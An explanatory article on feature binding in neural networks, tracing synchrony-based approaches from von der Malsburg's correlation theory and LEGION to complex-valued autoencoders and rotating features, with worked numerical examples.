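# Oscillatory and synchrony-based neural networks for feature binding

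## What is feature binding, and how could timing achieve it?

Feature binding means representing which features, such as colour, shape and place, belong to the same object. Oscillatory and synchrony-based neural networks are artificial networks that do this with timing. The units for one object's features share a phase (a position within a repeating cycle), and the units for another object's features have a different phase. The idea comes from a hypothesis about the brain that Peter Milner raised in 1974 and Christoph von der Malsburg developed in his 1981 correlation theory. Neuroscientists still dispute the hypothesis, but engineers have built on it, from small models in the 1980s to image-processing networks in 2026.

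### The superposition catastrophe

Suppose a network has just four units (artificial neurons), one each for red, blue, circle and square. A picture of a red circle and a blue square switches on all four, and so does a picture of a blue circle and a red square. Any later stage that receives only those four activities gets the same input both times, so it has to respond the same way both times.

Von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. It arises only with at least two objects, which helps explain how machine learning got so far without dealing with it. Most pattern-recognition benchmarks show a single prominent object, as *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) points out, so every active feature must belong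 to that object.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the information lost when a scene is described only by its features. They compare two codes. The feature code records whether each feature is present (1) or absent (0), and the object code does the same for every possible object, such as "red circle". The object code determines the feature code, since a scene with a red circle must contain red, but the feature code does not determine the object code. In both scenes above, the feature code is 1, 1, 1, 1, so it carries zero bits about which scene it is. If the two scenes are equally likely, the object code carries one bit, which is the binding information.

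The binding problem is worse in some parts of a real network than in others. Huang and colleagues trained small read-out networks on the internal activity of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a vector of numbers for each. The single vector that summarises the whole image held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it. This suggests that keeping places separate also keeps most objects separate, and that binding information is lost when everything has to fit into one vector. *I Walk the Line* (2026) likewise describes widespread evidence of binding mechanisms in vision, language and multimodal transformers, none of which depend on synchrony. Since other mechanisms can also bind features, the case for synchrony has to be that it binds them better, more flexibly or with fewer resources.

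Some researchers doubt that there is a binding problem to solve, at least in brains. In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue that visual neurons respond to several features at once and that artificial networks see well without separating and rejoining features, so the problem may only reflect how theorists have divided up vision. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases where human binding goes wrong. In one display, dots in the centre pair colour and direction of motion in the opposite way to dots at the edges, yet people who look at the centre can see the central pairing everywhere. This is hard to explain if colour and motion never need joining. The debate matters less for artificial networks, because the four-unit example is about a code and holds however the cortex works.

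Binding in this sense is information processing, and a system succeeds at it by attaching the right colours to the right shapes. "Binding" also refers to the puzzle of why a subject has many simultaneous experiences as a single experience. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) argue in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* that a system that binds information does not necessarily have this unified experience.

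### Combinations, containers and tags

The simplest solution is to have a unit for every combination, such as one for red circles and another for blue circles. This works, and may be sensible for a few familiar combinations, but the number of units grows quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten places need 30 units if each feature has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does. Adding ten sizes raises these totals to 40 and 10,000. Combination units also generalise poorly. A network with a separate unit for "top" can use it with a new shape, whereas a unit for "square at the top" doesn't help with a circle.

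Another remedy gives each object its own slot, a separate vector that holds only that object's features. Slots are easy to read out and compare. The difficulty, as Greff and colleagues explain, is routing. If all the slots are identical, the network needs some way to distinguish them so that they don't all fill with the same object. The number of slots is also typically fixed in advance.

The remaining option keeps one shared set of feature units and tags each active unit, so that features with matching tags belong together. The tag could be the moment a neuron fires or an extra number. Since the tag is independent of the feature, any feature can pair with any other, including pairs that never occurred in training. But if the scene has two red objects, the single red unit needs two tags at once, a problem that Greff and colleagues point out and that is hard to solve.

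### Phase as the tag

An oscillator is anything that repeats the same cycle, such as a pendulum or a neuron that fires rhythmically. Its frequency is the number of cycles it completes per second. Its phase is its position in the cycle, expressed as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. At 40 cycles per second, a full cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so two neurons that fire 12.5 milliseconds apart are 180 degrees out of phase. Synchrony is a stable phase relation between units, usually with no phase difference.

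With phases available, the two scenes come apart:

| Unit | Activity in both scenes | Phase: red circle, blue square | Phase: blue circle, red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | on | 0° | 0° |
| Blue | on | 180° | 180° |
| Circle | on | 0° | 180° |
| Square | on | 180° | 0° |

The activities still match, so the difference is all in the last two columns. A later unit that responds only when its inputs arrive together could detect it. Only relative phase matters, so adding 90 degrees to every phase would not change the grouping.

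A program can implement everything in the table without real oscillation by storing the phase as a number next to the activity. Greff and colleagues describe complex-valued neurons that do this, where the size of a complex number represents the activity and its angle represents the group. Many of the engineered networks use this method, so "synchrony" in them may mean that angles are equal even though nothing oscillates.

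### How oscillators pull one another into phase

A person can write the right phases into a table. In a working network they have to come about through the interaction of the units, and the usual mathematics for that is the Kuramoto model, after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, start from it in this form (with J where K stands here):

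dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The left side is the speed at which the phase θᵢ of oscillator i advances. The first term on the right, ωᵢ, is the oscillator's natural frequency, which is its speed when nothing acts on it. Each other oscillator j pulls on i with a strength set by the coupling Kᵢⱼ. When j is slightly ahead, the sine is positive and i speeds up, and when j is slightly behind, i slows down. A negative coupling instead pushes the two oscillators toward opposite phases.

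Two oscillators are enough to show the main behaviour. Chew, Saw and Pang (2019), in *Stability of anti-bunched buses and local unidirectional Kuramoto oscillators*, work the case through, having come to it from the problem of buses that bunch up on a loop route. Let φ be the phase of the faster oscillator minus that of the slower one, and let both pull with the same strength K. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

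dφ/dt = (difference in natural frequency) − 2K sin φ

The 2 is there because each oscillator acts on the other. If the natural frequencies differ by 1 radian per unit of time and K is 1, the gap stops changing when 2 sin φ = 1, which happens at 30 and 150 degrees. Only the 30-degree gap is stable. At 40 degrees the right side of the equation is about −0.29, so the gap shrinks towards 30; at 20 degrees it is about +0.32, so the gap grows towards 30. Near 150 degrees the signs are reversed, so any small disturbance moves the gap further from 150. The oscillators therefore settle with the faster one 30 degrees ahead. The faster one has slowed by half a unit and the slower one has sped up by half a unit, so they turn at the same rate.

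With K = 0.4, the oscillators cannot lock. The coupling term reaches 0.8 at most, so the gap always grows at a rate of at least 0.2, and the faster oscillator keeps lapping the slower one. The gap grows most slowly at 90 degrees and fastest at 270. Each lap takes about 10.5 units of time, against 6.3 with no coupling, so the coupling still slows the drift. The threshold for locking is half the difference in natural frequency, here K = 0.5, but the value depends on how K is defined. Dörfler and Bullo (2010), in *On the Critical Coupling for Kuramoto Oscillators*, divide K by the number of oscillators, which puts the threshold for the same pair at K = 1.

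Oscillators locked 30 degrees apart are synchronized in the sense that their phase difference stays constant, but their phases are not equal. Dörfler and Bullo note that all phases can converge to one common angle only if all natural frequencies are identical. Raising K to 5 in the example reduces the gap to less than 6 degrees. Binding still works with a small gap, as long as the phases of other objects are much further away.

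To keep objects separate, a network also needs negative couplings, which push oscillators apart in phase. If two oscillators have equal natural frequencies and K = −1, their phase difference obeys dφ/dt = 2 sin φ, which is stable only at 180 degrees. The phases of the first scene therefore follow if red and circle have a positive coupling, blue and square do too, and every coupling across the two pairs is negative. But these couplings are right only for that scene. A blue circle and a red square need different ones, and anyone setting them by hand must already know which features belong together. Greff and colleagues distinguish representation (keeping objects separate once found) from segregation (finding them in the raw input). Phase addresses representation, but segregation needs couplings or weights that respond to the image, for instance through units tied to places, so that "red here"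 attracts "circle here". Much of the work in building a synchrony network goes into segregation.

### The machine-learning toolkit

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. This relies on the error changing smoothly as the weights change, which is one reason so many of the networks use complex-valued units, which largely meet that condition, instead of brief pulses, which don't.

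An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller set of activations, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. The error is the difference between the original and the copy, so training needs no labels. Compression forces the network to exploit regularities, and one of the strongest is that parts of the same object predict one another better than parts of different objects do. Synchrony autoencoders give units phases in the hope that the network will use them to record which parts predict one another.

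Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, updates each element (in an image, usually a patch) with a weighted average of the others. The network computes a similarity score for each pair, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each exponential by their total so that the weights add up to 1. For example, two scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Miyato and colleagues use attention to set the couplings between oscillators, so the couplings, like the weights, depend on the input image.

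Most of the recent networks are compared on unsupervised object discovery, which means separating the objects in an image without any training on labelled objects. The network outputs a set of masks, each marking the pixels it assigns to one object. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well these masks match the true ones. It is based on how many pairs of pixels both groupings treat the same way, either putting the two pixels together or keeping them apart, and it is corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose four pixels truly form two objects of two pixels each, and a model puts three in one group and leaves one alone. The model is right about three of the six pairs, but any three-and-one split would do equally well, so the ARI is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, or 100 in papers that use percentages.

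Most papers report FG-ARI, which is lenient because it counts only the pixels of foreground objects. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the score does not penalise errors that affect only the background, and *xMOD* (2025) adds that counting by pixels favours models that get the large objects right. Mean best overlap (MBO) is stricter about outlines. For each true mask, it finds the predicted mask with the best overlap, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and averages the results. If a model finds every object but each mask also covers an area of background equal to the object's own, its FG-ARI is 100 and its MBO is 50.

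## How did the first synchrony networks work?

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of pulses per second averaged over a short period. Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, argued that conventional brain theory has no way to express relations between active cells, such as the fact that two of them represent parts of the same object. Averaging discards the fine timing of the pulses. In the correlation theory, this timing carries the missing information, and cells are grouped together when their signals rise and fall together.

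The theory also requires connections that change quickly. Von der Malsburg proposed that synapses, the junctions between neurons, switch between a conducting and a non-conducting state depending on whether the two cells' signals are correlated. This creates a feedback loop in which correlated signals strengthen the connection, which makes the signals more correlated. The fast changes serve as short-term memory, and slower changes store long-term memories. Switching off connections that aren't currently useful also reduces interference between stored memories.

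### A cocktail party with 20 cells

Five years later, *A Neural Cocktail-Party Processor* (von der Malsburg and Schneider, 1986) turned the theory into a working simulation. The title refers to people's ability to follow one voice in a noisy room. The ear splits sound into frequencies, and the frequencies of two voices are interleaved, so the listener has to work out which ones come from the same speaker. To do this, the model relies on all the frequencies of one sound starting and stopping together.

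The network has 20 excitatory cells, ten for the frequencies of each sound, and each excites all the others. A single inhibitory cell receives input from all 20 and suppresses them. Under steady input, an excitatory cell alternates between bursts of activity and silence.

If the second sound starts one time step (roughly a millisecond) after the first, the cells for the first sound burst first and shut off first. The ten cells for the second sound then lose their excitation, but the inhibition fades more slowly and is still high, so their burst takes longer to finish and the delay grows from one step to two. The delay keeps growing with every burst, and by about step 40 the two groups alternate with no overlap. Mutual excitation works against this separation whenever both groups are active. Von der Malsburg and Schneider chose the connection strength so that a one-step delay between the sounds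 would grow, while small differences among the cells for one sound would not.

Fast synapses then preserved the result. After one simulated second, connections were strong within each group and weak between the groups. Von der Malsburg and Schneider then started both sounds at the same moment. A fresh network would have treated them as one sound, but this one separated them again, usually within 80 to 100 steps. Random noise started the separation, and the altered connections completed it.

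Von der Malsburg and Schneider called the model "only a caricature". Its two sounds shared no frequencies, and the model began to have trouble when one sound had 14 components and the other had six. They also knew of no direct evidence that synapses change as the model requires. Still, the groups formed because the cells responded to a cue in the input, so nobody had to assign the phases by hand.

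### LEGION: neighbours excite, everyone inhibits

Wang and Terman (1997) pointed out in *Image Segmentation Based on Oscillatory Correlation* that a network connecting every cell to every other has no information about which pixels are next to each other, so it tends to bind everything that is active at the same time. Their alternative, LEGION (locally excitatory globally inhibitory oscillator network), has one oscillator per pixel. Each oscillator excites only its neighbours, and one global inhibitor suppresses the whole grid.

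Wang (2006), in *LEGION*, gives the equations for each oscillator:

dx/dt = 3x − x³ + 2 − y + I + S + noise

dy/dt = ε[α(1 + tanh(x/β)) − y]

Here x is the oscillator's activity, y is a variable that inhibits x and changes slowly because ε is small, I is the input from the pixel, and S is the influence of the rest of the network. The tanh term works almost like a switch, so y climbs towards 2α while x is high and falls towards 0 while x is low. This makes a relaxation oscillator, which spends nearly all its time in either an active phase (x high) or a silent phase (x low) and jumps quickly between them.

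With I = 0.2 and no influence from other oscillators, a silent oscillator jumps up when y falls to 0.2, and an active one jumps down when y rises to 4.2. Oscillators outside the objects have negative I. They stay silent because y would have to fall below 0 for them to jump up, which it cannot do.

The influence of the network on oscillator i is

Sᵢ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ H(xₖ − θₓ) − W_z H(z − θ_z)

H equals 1 when the quantity in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Each active neighbour k therefore adds its weight Wᵢₖ, and the inhibitor z subtracts W_z while it is on. The inhibitor follows dz/dt = φ(σ − z), where σ is 1 if any oscillator in the network is active and 0 otherwise. It switches on and off quickly because φ is large. S adds to I, so it moves the two jumping points to 0.2 + S and 4.2 + S.

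Now take an image of a disc and a separate bar. In Wang and Terman's 1997 simulations, α was 6 and ε was 0.02, each of an interior oscillator's four neighbours added 2, and the inhibitor subtracted 1.5. Leaving out the noise, those settings produce this cycle:

1. Every oscillator is silent and every y is falling. An oscillator in the disc reaches 0.2 first and jumps up, which switches on the inhibitor.
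2. Its neighbours in the disc now have S = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they can jump at 0.7 instead of 0.2. Each one that jumps helps its own neighbours, and an oscillator with two active neighbours can jump at 2.7. Activity spreads quickly across the disc.
3. Oscillators in the bar have no active neighbours, so S = −1.5 and y would have to fall to −1.3. It can't fall below 0, so the whole bar stays silent.
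4. In the disc, y climbs towards 12. With four active neighbours, S is 6.5 and an oscillator jumps down at 10.7. The first to do so takes 2 away from each neighbour, which lowers their jumping point to 8.7. They have already passed that value, so they jump down too.
5. With nothing active, the inhibitor switches off. In the bar, y has fallen below 0.2 in the meantime, so the bar jumps up. The disc stays silent because its y has to fall all the way from 10.7.

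The disc is active for about 110 time units and then takes about 200 to recover, which is long enough for the bar's entire active phase. The two regions keep alternating for as long as the image is present.

If the oscillators start at random phases, a region may need several cycles to synchronize fully. Wang reports that he and Terman proved in 1995 that, with suitable settings, a network showing m separate regions synchronizes each one and separates them all within m cycles. In Wang and Terman's *Synchrony and Desynchrony in Neural Oscillator Networks*, a 20-by-20 grid showing the word OHIO separated the four letters within three cycles. The oscillators' sudden jumps help the network synchronize quickly. Wang and Terman argued that oscillators with smooth, sinusoidal cycles are much worse at synchronizing quickly through local connections.

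The original network treated every isolated speck in a real image as a region, so in 1997 Wang and Terman changed it to let an oscillator start a jump only if enough of its neighbourhood was active with it. They also found that the network can separate only a limited number of regions, and that this limit depends largely on how long the silent phase is compared with the active phase. With one choice of settings, the network never separated nine letters into more than five groups, and some groups contained several letters.

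For photographs, they replaced the differential equations with a faster algorithm, which also removed this limit. The algorithm sets the connection strength between neighbouring pixels to 255/(1 + d), where d is their difference in brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. In one version, a pixel joins an active neighbour if their connection strength is greater than the global inhibition. One run on an aerial photograph set inhibition to 20, so pixels joined if they differed by 11 levels or less. The run produced 17 regions, including lakes, fields and a parkway.

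A simpler program that starts at the same pixels and keeps adding neighbours within 11 brightness levels would find the same regions as the oscillators. Wang and Terman list this kind of "region growing" among the older methods. They argued for LEGION partly because physical oscillators could work on all the pixels in parallel. But LEGION's results on photographs are weak evidence that synchrony finds objects, since the brightness rule determines the regions and the phases only record them.

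### MAGIC: learning what to group

People chose the grouping rules in the cocktail-party processor and LEGION. In the early 1990s, Mozer, Zemel and Behrmann trained a network called MAGIC to learn its own (*Learning to Segment Images Using Dynamic Feature Binding*). Each image contained two outlines, such as a rectangle and a diamond, made of short line segments in four orientations on a 15-by-20 grid. Each possible segment had a feature unit with a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude was fixed at 1 if the segment was present and 0 if it was absent, while the phase started at a random value. The task was to give all the segments of one outline the same phase and those of the other outline the opposite phase.

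A second layer of hidden units did the grouping. Each hidden unit exchanged signals with a 4-by-4 patch of the grid through weights that also had a magnitude and a phase. The hidden unit subtracted the phase of each weight from the phase of the incoming signal and added the results as vectors. The network added the phase of each weight back when signals returned to the feature units.

For example, suppose two segments have phases of 0 and 60 degrees, and equally strong weights connect them to a single hidden unit. If both weights have a phase of 0, the arrows add up to one pointing at 30 degrees, and both segments receive 30 degrees back, so they are bound. If the weights have phases of 0 and 180 degrees instead, the sum points at 300 degrees, and the segments receive 300 and 120 degrees, which puts them in opposite phases. The weight pattern therefore determines which segments go together.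 The full network had many overlapping hidden units, so signals went back and forth up to 30 times per image during training.

Mozer and colleagues trained the network on examples that labeled each segment with the outline it belonged to. They compared the network's phases with a target of 0 degrees for one outline and 180 for the other, ignoring any shift shared by all the phases, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. Performance was stable after about 10,000 examples. Many of the learned weights gave segments along the same line the same phase, which matches a principle that psychologists had found in human vision. The network also tended to put horizontal and vertical segments in the opposite phase from diagonal ones. This separates upright rectangles from diamonds, but it would tend to split an octagon, which has both kinds of edge.

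MAGIC could separate two overlapping diamonds even though their overlap formed a third, illusory diamond. But some of its solutions were consistent within small patches of the image but not across the whole image. Mozer and colleagues thought that processing the image at several scales at once might fix this. MAGIC showed that a network can learn to bind features using phase, though it learned only from labelled examples, and these experiments used just two simple outlines at a time.

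### Binding parts to places and people to roles

A list of parts is not enough to identify an object. A cone on top of a brick and a brick on top of a cone both contain a cone, a brick, something above and something below. In 1992, John Hummel and Irving Biederman published a model of shape recognition that used synchrony to tell such arrangements apart. The model follows Biederman's theory that people recognize objects as arrangements of simple volumes called geons, such as cones and bricks.

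In *Dynamic Binding*, their 1990 account of the approach, the model starts from the edges in a drawing. Arrangements of edges activate units for properties that hardly change with viewpoint, such as corners, symmetry and parallel lines. The result is a description of the object's geons and the relations between them. For the cone on the brick, the "cone" and "above" units fire together, and the "brick" and "below" units fire together at another moment. If the parts change places, the same four units are active, but "cone" fires with "below" and "brick" fires with "above".

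In Hummel and Biederman's model, special fast links make edge units fire together when, for example, their edges line up or meet at a corner, and later units inherit this timing. Hummel and Biederman chose these conditions themselves, and Mozer and colleagues described the grouping rules as simple and fixed in advance. The model's achievement was to use the groups so that its later stages could respond to an object's structure as well as its parts.

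The same method can bind people to roles in a sentence. In *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1989) wanted to explain how people draw many everyday inferences instantly and without effort. Their system, SHRUTI, was meant to encode millions of facts and rules in simple, slow units like neurons. Rhythmic activity spreads through the network, and units that fire in synchrony are bound to each other (Ajjanagadde and Shastri, *Rules and Variables in Neural Nets*). SHRUTI reached a wide audience through a 1993 version of the 1989 paper.

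Suppose the network stores the fact that John gave Mary a book, and the rule that whoever receives something owns it. The question is whether Mary owns the book. The network has units for John, Mary and the book, and separate units for roles. "Giving" has a giver, a recipient and a gift, while "owning" has an owner and a possession. In this example, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds.

To ask the question, someone makes the "Mary" and "owner" units fire together at the start of every cycle, and the "book" and "possession" units fire together 10 milliseconds later. The rule consists of connections from "owner" to "recipient" and from "possession" to "gift". These connections pass on the timing, so "recipient" starts firing with "Mary" and "gift" starts firing with "book". The "giver" unit stays silent because nothing drives it. The network has now turned the original question into the question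 of whether anyone gave Mary the book.

The stored fact has its own unit, which responds only if it receives uninterrupted input for a whole cycle. Each role unit can interrupt that input unless the right person or thing fires at the same moment. "Recipient" fires with "Mary" and "gift" fires with "book", so neither interrupts. The fact unit becomes active, and its signal travels back along the rule to the units for owning, where it counts as a "yes". If the question had been whether John owns the book, "recipient" would have fired with "John" and interrupted the input to the fact unit, so there would have been no "yes".

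All the stored facts receive the signals in parallel, so an answer takes longer when it needs a longer chain of rules, but not when the network stores more facts. The connections are not specific to Mary or the book, so the same rule works for any recipient and any gift, which is an advantage over having a unit for every combination.

If a line of reasoning in SHRUTI involves two acts of giving, the "giver" unit has to fire in two phases at once, just as a single "red" unit does when a scene has two red objects. SHRUTI therefore has several copies of the units for each relation. Each person or thing also needs its own phase, which limits how many a chain of reasoning can involve. The designers supplied the roles, rules and connections, so SHRUTI showed how a network could use knowledge in this form but not how it could learn it.

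### Why the work lost momentum

Recordings of synchronous activity in the visual cortex of cats, published in 1988 and 1989, drew many modellers to the idea of binding by synchrony, but their networks stayed small. Reviewing the field in 1997, Wang and Terman wrote that nobody had tried the earlier oscillator models on anything close to a real image. Methods that learned to segment, including MAGIC, had handled only small synthetic images.

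This work probably declined because other networks improved much faster once researchers could train them on large collections of images, rather than because of any particular experiment. Those networks learned their features from data, while most synchrony models needed a person to decide which edges, pixels or roles should attract one another.

LEGION was also poorly suited to training, which needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights. Its function H is flat except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in its input usually doesn't change its output. MAGIC's complex-valued units don't have this problem, and researchers returned to their design for deep networks in the 2010s.

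## How can a network label objects with complex numbers?

A complex number combines two ordinary numbers, called its real and imaginary parts. It can be drawn on a plane as an arrow whose length is its magnitude and whose angle is its phase. For example, a real part of 0 and an imaginary part of 2 give an arrow of length 2 that points at 90 degrees. In a complex-valued unit, the length represents the unit's activity and the angle serves as the object tag.

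Adding complex numbers means laying their arrows end to end. Two arrows that point the same way make a longer one, and two equal arrows that point opposite ways cancel. A unit that adds its inputs therefore responds differently depending on whether they agree in phase. MAGIC used this property but needed labelled examples to learn from, which its successors did not.

### Adding phases to a trained network

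In *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks*, Reichert and Serre (2013) added phase only after training. They first trained ordinary deep Boltzmann machines, networks whose layers send signals both up and down and which learn to generate images like those in their training set. The training images were black and white and contained simple shapes such as bars or triangles. They then kept the learned weights, gave every unit a phase and ran the networks on new images. The pixels fixed the magnitudes of the bottom layer, and its phases started at random. Over tens or hundreds of rounds of signals, each unit took on the phase of its summed input.

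The obvious rule, in which a unit adds its weighted inputs as arrows and responds to the length of the sum, has two problems. If two inputs each have a magnitude of 1 and a weight of 1, their sum has length 2 when their phases match, √2 (about 1.41) when they are 90 degrees apart, and 0 when they are 180 degrees apart. Two strong excitatory inputs could therefore leave the unit silent, which Reichert and Serre considered biologically unrealistic. An inhibitory input acting alone would also excite the unit, because multiplying by −1 turns an arrow through 180 degrees without shortening it.

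Their remedy was to average the length of the sum with the total that an ordinary network would compute, which ignores phase:

magnitude = ½ |Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ wⱼ|zⱼ|

Here zⱼ is a complex input, |zⱼ| is its magnitude and wⱼ is its weight. The two inputs now give these results:

| Phase difference | Length of the sum | Phase-blind total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 2 | 1.71 |
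| 180° | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The unit still responds most strongly to inputs that agree, but disagreement no longer silences it.

The averaging matters more for binding when one group of inputs outweighs the rest. Suppose two inputs at 0 degrees give a magnitude of 2. A third input of the same strength raises the magnitude to 3 if it is also at 0 degrees, but only to 2.62 if it is at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the magnitude stays at 2, because the length of the sum falls by 1 while the phase-blind total rises by 1. Inhibition works the same way. A third input with a weight of −1 lowers the magnitude to 1 if it is in phase with the other two, and has no effect if it is in the opposite phase. An input therefore loses influence on the unit's magnitude as it moves out of phase, even though the connection is still there. Later papers call this the gating mechanism.

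In one test, each image had six horizontal and six vertical bars on a grid of 20 by 20 pixels. Each hidden unit received input from only a 7-by-7 patch, so no unit could represent a whole bar. The pixels along a bar still often ended up with the same phase, except where bars crossed, though some bars shared a phase with others. Another test had four corner pieces arranged in a square and four more scattered around. The corners of the square usually synchronized. Each unit in the first hidden layer could receive input from only one corner, so the grouping must have come from higher layers. Reichert and Serre could also select the hidden units with a particular phase and decode them into an image of one object, so phase labelled features inside the network as well as pixels.

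They gave no scores and reported that adding phases to a trained network did not always work. The developers of the Complex AutoEncoder later reimplemented the method and got an FG-ARI of 0.744 on images of two shapes, but only 0.419 on three shapes and 0.175 on a handwritten digit with a shape. They thought their version performed worse than the original. Still, training a network without phases does nothing to favor weights that use them well.

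### The Complex AutoEncoder

*Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) used complex values from the start of training. The network takes a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel's brightness becomes a magnitude, and every phase starts at 0. Five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position, shrink the grid to 4 by 4. Two fully connected layers compress the result to 64 complex values and expand it again, and five more convolutional layers restore it to full size.

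Each layer does the following:

1. It applies its weights, which are ordinary real numbers, to the real parts of its inputs and separately to the imaginary parts. This is the same as adding weighted arrows.
2. It adds a learned amount to the magnitude of each sum and another learned amount, the phase bias, to its phase.
3. It applies the same weights to the magnitudes of the inputs alone, and averages the result with the magnitude from step 2. This is Reichert and Serre's gate.
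4. It rescales the averaged magnitudes and replaces negative ones with zero, without changing the phases.

The network rescales the output magnitudes, and training reduces the average squared difference between them and the brightness of the original pixels. This error does not include the output phases or any information about objects.

The network has a phase bias because every phase starts at 0. A real weight can only keep an arrow's direction or reverse it, so without the bias every arrow would stay on a single line. When Löwe and colleagues removed the bias, the score on two-shape images fell from 1.000 to 0.100.

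Training a network to reconstruct its input separates objects because the phases inside the network affect the output magnitudes. The features of a triangle have to combine to redraw it. If their phases conflict, the features weaken one another and the reconstruction gets worse, so training pushes their phases closer together.

Because of the gate, training favors different phases for different objects. Suppose a pixel inside a triangle should have a magnitude of 2, and two triangle features each contribute 1. A feature of a nearby square also connects to that pixel with a weight of 1, because the network uses the same weights for every image. If the square has the same phase as the triangle, the pixel's magnitude is 3, which is too bright. If it has the opposite phase, the magnitude is the correct 2, so the error is lower when the two objects have different phases.

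The ablations fit this account. Without the gate, the score on two-shape images dropped to 0.074 and the reconstruction error grew roughly tenfold. The full network also reconstructed images 40 per cent more accurately on two shapes, and 85 per cent more accurately on three, than the same autoencoder with real numbers. Some of that advantage could come from having two numbers per unit instead of one.

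Löwe and colleagues turned phases into masks with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They gave it the correct number of objects and left out pixels where objects overlap. The Complex AutoEncoder scored 1.000 on both two and three shapes, and 0.971 on a digit with a shape. It still scored 0.948 when each image contained two identical triangles, which a code for shape alone could not separate. Phase was therefore not simply a code for shape, although the trained network usually gave a particular type of shape the same phase in every image. With four objects per image, the score fell to 0.669.

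The Complex AutoEncoder processes an image in a single pass, in which each unit computes one complex number whose phase acts as a label. The units don't oscillate, so they have no natural frequency or firing time. As in real synchrony, only relative phase matters. Adding 90 degrees to every input phase adds 90 degrees to every output phase and leaves the reconstructed image unchanged. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, distinguish networks of this kind, where phase has no content and only marks a group, from networks that compute with oscillatory dynamics.

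### Contrastive training for colour images

Colour was a problem for the Complex AutoEncoder, partly because it makes the phases hard to score. A pixel in a colour image has separate red, green and blue values, so the network outputs three complex numbers for it. For a pure red pixel, the green and blue outputs have magnitudes close to zero, which makes their phases essentially random. The scoring has to discount these phases, but the discounted phases differ between a red object and a blue one, so the clustering can separate the objects by colour even if the network hasn't learned to separate them.

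In *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested colour images from three computer-generated collections: Tetrominoes (Tetris-like blocks), dSprites (two to five flat shapes) and CLEVR (up to six solid objects). The original network scored close to 0 on all three, but it also reproduced the images poorly. Stanić and colleagues removed the final rescaling step and changed how the decoder enlarges its grid. These changes alone raised the score on Tetrominoes from 0.00 to 0.78, so much of the original failure was due to an unsuitable decoder.

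On CLEVR the redesigned network still scored only 0.27, and the phases of different objects were often too close together to separate reliably. Contrastive training adds a second term to the error to push these phases apart. It picks a random place in the network's grid and compares magnitudes to find other places with similar or different features. This term shrinks as the phases at the chosen place move closer to those at a similar place and farther from those at several dissimilar ones. Contrastive training doubled the CLEVR score to 0.54. The gains on the other two collections were smaller than the variation between training runs.

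Grouping features by similarity does not always separate objects correctly. The network sometimes grouped a yellow cube with a yellow ball, and it split the bright reflection on a shiny ball from the rest of the ball. Reviewers also worried that the scoring method allowed objects to be separated by colour. Stanić and colleagues replied that both versions of their network reconstructed the images almost perfectly and were scored the same way, so colour alone could not explain why contrastive training did better. When they rescored the networks without discounting any phases, the results hardly changed on dSprites and CLEVR. The results got worse on Tetrominoes, but contrastive training still did better.

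### From angles to directions in space

A phase is a position on a circle, which limits how many objects can have phases that are far apart. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2023) replaced each complex number with a vector of n numbers. The vector's length still represents the presence of a feature, while its direction, which can now vary in more than one dimension, represents the object. The network applies the same weights to all n numbers but learns a separate bias for each, which lets it rotate features. The gate works as before, with these vectors in place of complex numbers.

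Löwe and colleagues also changed the scoring so that a pixel's colour no longer determines its cluster. They scale the vector in each colour channel to length 1, discard vectors that were originally very short, and average the rest. Rotating features then scored 0.959 on images of ten shapes, though each shape had its own colour and came with a depth value. In images of four shapes with random colours, the network tended to group shapes of the same colour. Giving it the depth of each object fixed this, but photographs do not normally come with depth values.

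For photographs, Löwe and colleagues therefore gave the network the output of DINO, a vision transformer already trained on many unlabeled images. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, this approach reached an MBO of 0.407. Dividing each image into rectangles scored 0.247, applying rotating features directly to pixels scored 0.282, and running k-means on DINO's output without rotating features scored 0.363. Most of the improvement over rectangles came from DINO, and rotating features added a smaller amount. Rotating features also tended to put several animals of one kind, such as a herd of cows, in the same group.

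The gate's formula is hard to interpret when inputs are neither aligned nor exactly opposed, and the proof that it masks an input covers only exact opposition. *Binding Dynamics in Rotating Features* (Löwe, Locatello and Welling, 2024) introduces a more transparent replacement called cosine binding. Cosine binding first computes the ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. It then multiplies each weight by a factor that ranges from 1, for an input that points the same way as the sum, to 0, for an input that points the opposite way, and computes the sum again with the new weights. With two inputs at 0 degrees and one at 180, the factors are 1, 1 and 0, so the result is 2, as with the gate.

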